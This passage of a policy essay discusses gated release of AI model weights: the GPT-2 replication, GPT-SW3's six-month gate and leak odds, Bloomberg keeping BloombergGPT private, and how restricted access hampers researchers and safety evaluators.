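These terms took "extensive negotiation", and Solaiman and colleagues doubted that one standard agreement would suit everyone. They suggested vetting researchers once and then letting them use several models, as some genetics databases do. They also recognised that each additional partner raises the chance of an early release through a hack or leak.

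The partners apparently did not share the model. In August OpenAI reported that nobody had yet publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2. But it had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had signed its agreement.

Later that month one group published its replica. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe in *OpenGPT-2* how two master's students at Brown University, with no experience of language modelling, trained a model of the same size. They adapted the code of another text generator, Grover, and collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, much as OpenAI had. Google provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. On most test texts the replica predicted words about as well as the original. The group argued that many others could do the same, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written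 text.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His restraint made little difference once the Brown group had published. This is another case of the unilateralist's problem, here among people who had never received the weights.

OpenAI prevented a leak of GPT-2, but about six months after announcing it, the company could no longer control who used a similar model. In November OpenAI acknowledged that "motivated actors can replicate language models without model release." Replication takes longer when training costs more. A downloadable equivalent of GPT-3, for example, took about two years to appear.

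### A gate that lasts six months

The developers of GPT-SW3, a family of models for Swedish and its neighbouring languages, intended to gate the models only temporarily. Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-SW3*, describe a first phase in which the team checked each application by hand and gave the weights to Nordic researchers and organisations under a licence that limited their use. The team wanted to hear about flaws before deciding on an open release.

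This phase lasted about six months and revealed no significant flaws or harmful effects. The team then published the weights of its models, the largest of which has 40 billion parameters, under a slightly modified Apache 2.0 licence.

A model that is gated for only a short time before public release needs less protection, because recipients have less time to leak it and a leak does less damage if the public would soon get the files anyway. Suppose each of 100 recipients has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the model in a year. The chance of at least one leak is about 5% over six months and 39% over five years. Averaged over all cases, including those without a leak, the public gets the model four or five days early with a six-month gate and about 13 months early with a five-year gate. Making the gate ten times as long therefore makes this average almost 90 times as large.

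The calculation assumes a steady risk, which makes a short gate look safer than it is. LLaMA leaked within about a week, so a six-month gate would have included the most dangerous period.

It also assumes that the developer will release the model at the end. If the first users of GPT-SW3 had found a serious danger, the team would presumably have wanted to extend the six-month gated period indefinitely, but copies would already have been distributed. A developer that thinks this is a realistic possibility should protect the model from the start as if it might never release it. Light protection was reasonable for GPT-SW3, which was not unusually capable for its time.

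### Bloomberg's decision to keep its model

Bloomberg, the financial information company, decided not to give outsiders the weights of its 50-billion-parameter finance model on any terms. Its researchers described the model in *BloombergGPT* in March 2023, the month of the LLaMA leak. They considered Meta's approach of giving selected researchers access and concluded that it "isn't a guarantee that the model cannot be leaked."

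Bloomberg was mainly worried that a leak would expose its model's training data. The company sells access to information it has gathered over decades, and people can extract long passages of training text from a model's weights, so a leak could have given away part of what it sells. Bloomberg also feared that someone would use the model to imitate the press releases, news articles and company filings it was trained on.

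Bloomberg had a better reason for secrecy than Meta. People who couldn't get OPT-175B could use BLOOM for most purposes, but no open model would have exposed Bloomberg's archive. Bloomberg did publish a detailed account of the training to help others build their own models. *FinGPT* (2023), which describes an open alternative, still argues that keeping the model and data private hinders progress in the field. It puts the cost of training BloombergGPT at about $2.67 million, more than most university departments could spend on a replacement.

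### What researchers lose

Some researchers told Bucknall and Trager that they had dropped projects because they couldn't get enough access to suitable models. This particularly affected work on behaviour that appears only in the most capable models, since it can't be studied in smaller open ones. Withholding the weights can also disadvantage ordinary users. While testing GPT-SW3 with organisations across Swedish society, Ekgren and colleagues found a clear need for models that people could adapt and run on their own computers, even if these were slightly less capable than the best commercial ones.

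Withholding a model's internals can also make safety tests less reliable. Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that testers who use only prompts miss some dangerous abilities and hidden triggers that access to the internals helps to find. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation. This seems right for a small number of professional evaluators, whom a developer can supervise at its own offices, but it is a weaker argument for sending complete copies of the model to hundreds of academics.

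A developer that controls access can also influence what researchers say. It may choose friendly institutions, and researchers may fear losing access if they publish something unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes having a neutral board choose the recipients instead. This would reduce favouritism, but the developer would still run the service and could see what researchers were testing. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends legal safe harbours, which are promises not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. Researchers who have the weights need neither protection to continue an experiment, because the developer cannot switch off their copy.

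To make results reproducible, a developer could let researchers choose an exact version of a model and promise to keep it available for several years. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that offered both with assurances researchers could rely on. Gated weights solve this problem only for people who have them. The GLM-130B team, for example, was still waiting for access to OPT-175B.

Access programmes may also favour institutions that already have advantages. Five of the ten programmes in Lavinda's study accept only certain types of institution. *Beyond Release* (2025) adds that a developer that selects people from priority fields may miss useful work it didn't foresee. But a poor university can use an online service without buying a cluster of graphics chips, so a well-run service could reach more institutions than a gated release of a very large model.

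There is little evidence on how well current schemes work, and it is not very encouraging. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before their release in 2025, whereas under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer tests take up developers' staff time and can delay a release, and that the model may change so much during testing that evaluators test the wrong version.

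Academics can also have problems after a developer approves them. Lavinda, a chemist whose research group had received a 25-seat workspace through one of the programmes, asked the university for permission to use it, as its policy required even for free AI tools. After 18 days, the only response was an automated ticket. The university caused this delay, not the developer, and one case can't show how common such delays are. The wider study is small and relied on AI models to classify the programmes' terms. But both of its classification runs found that six of the ten programmes didn't state how long access lasts, and that seven reported nothing about whether recipients had used their access or what they had achieved.
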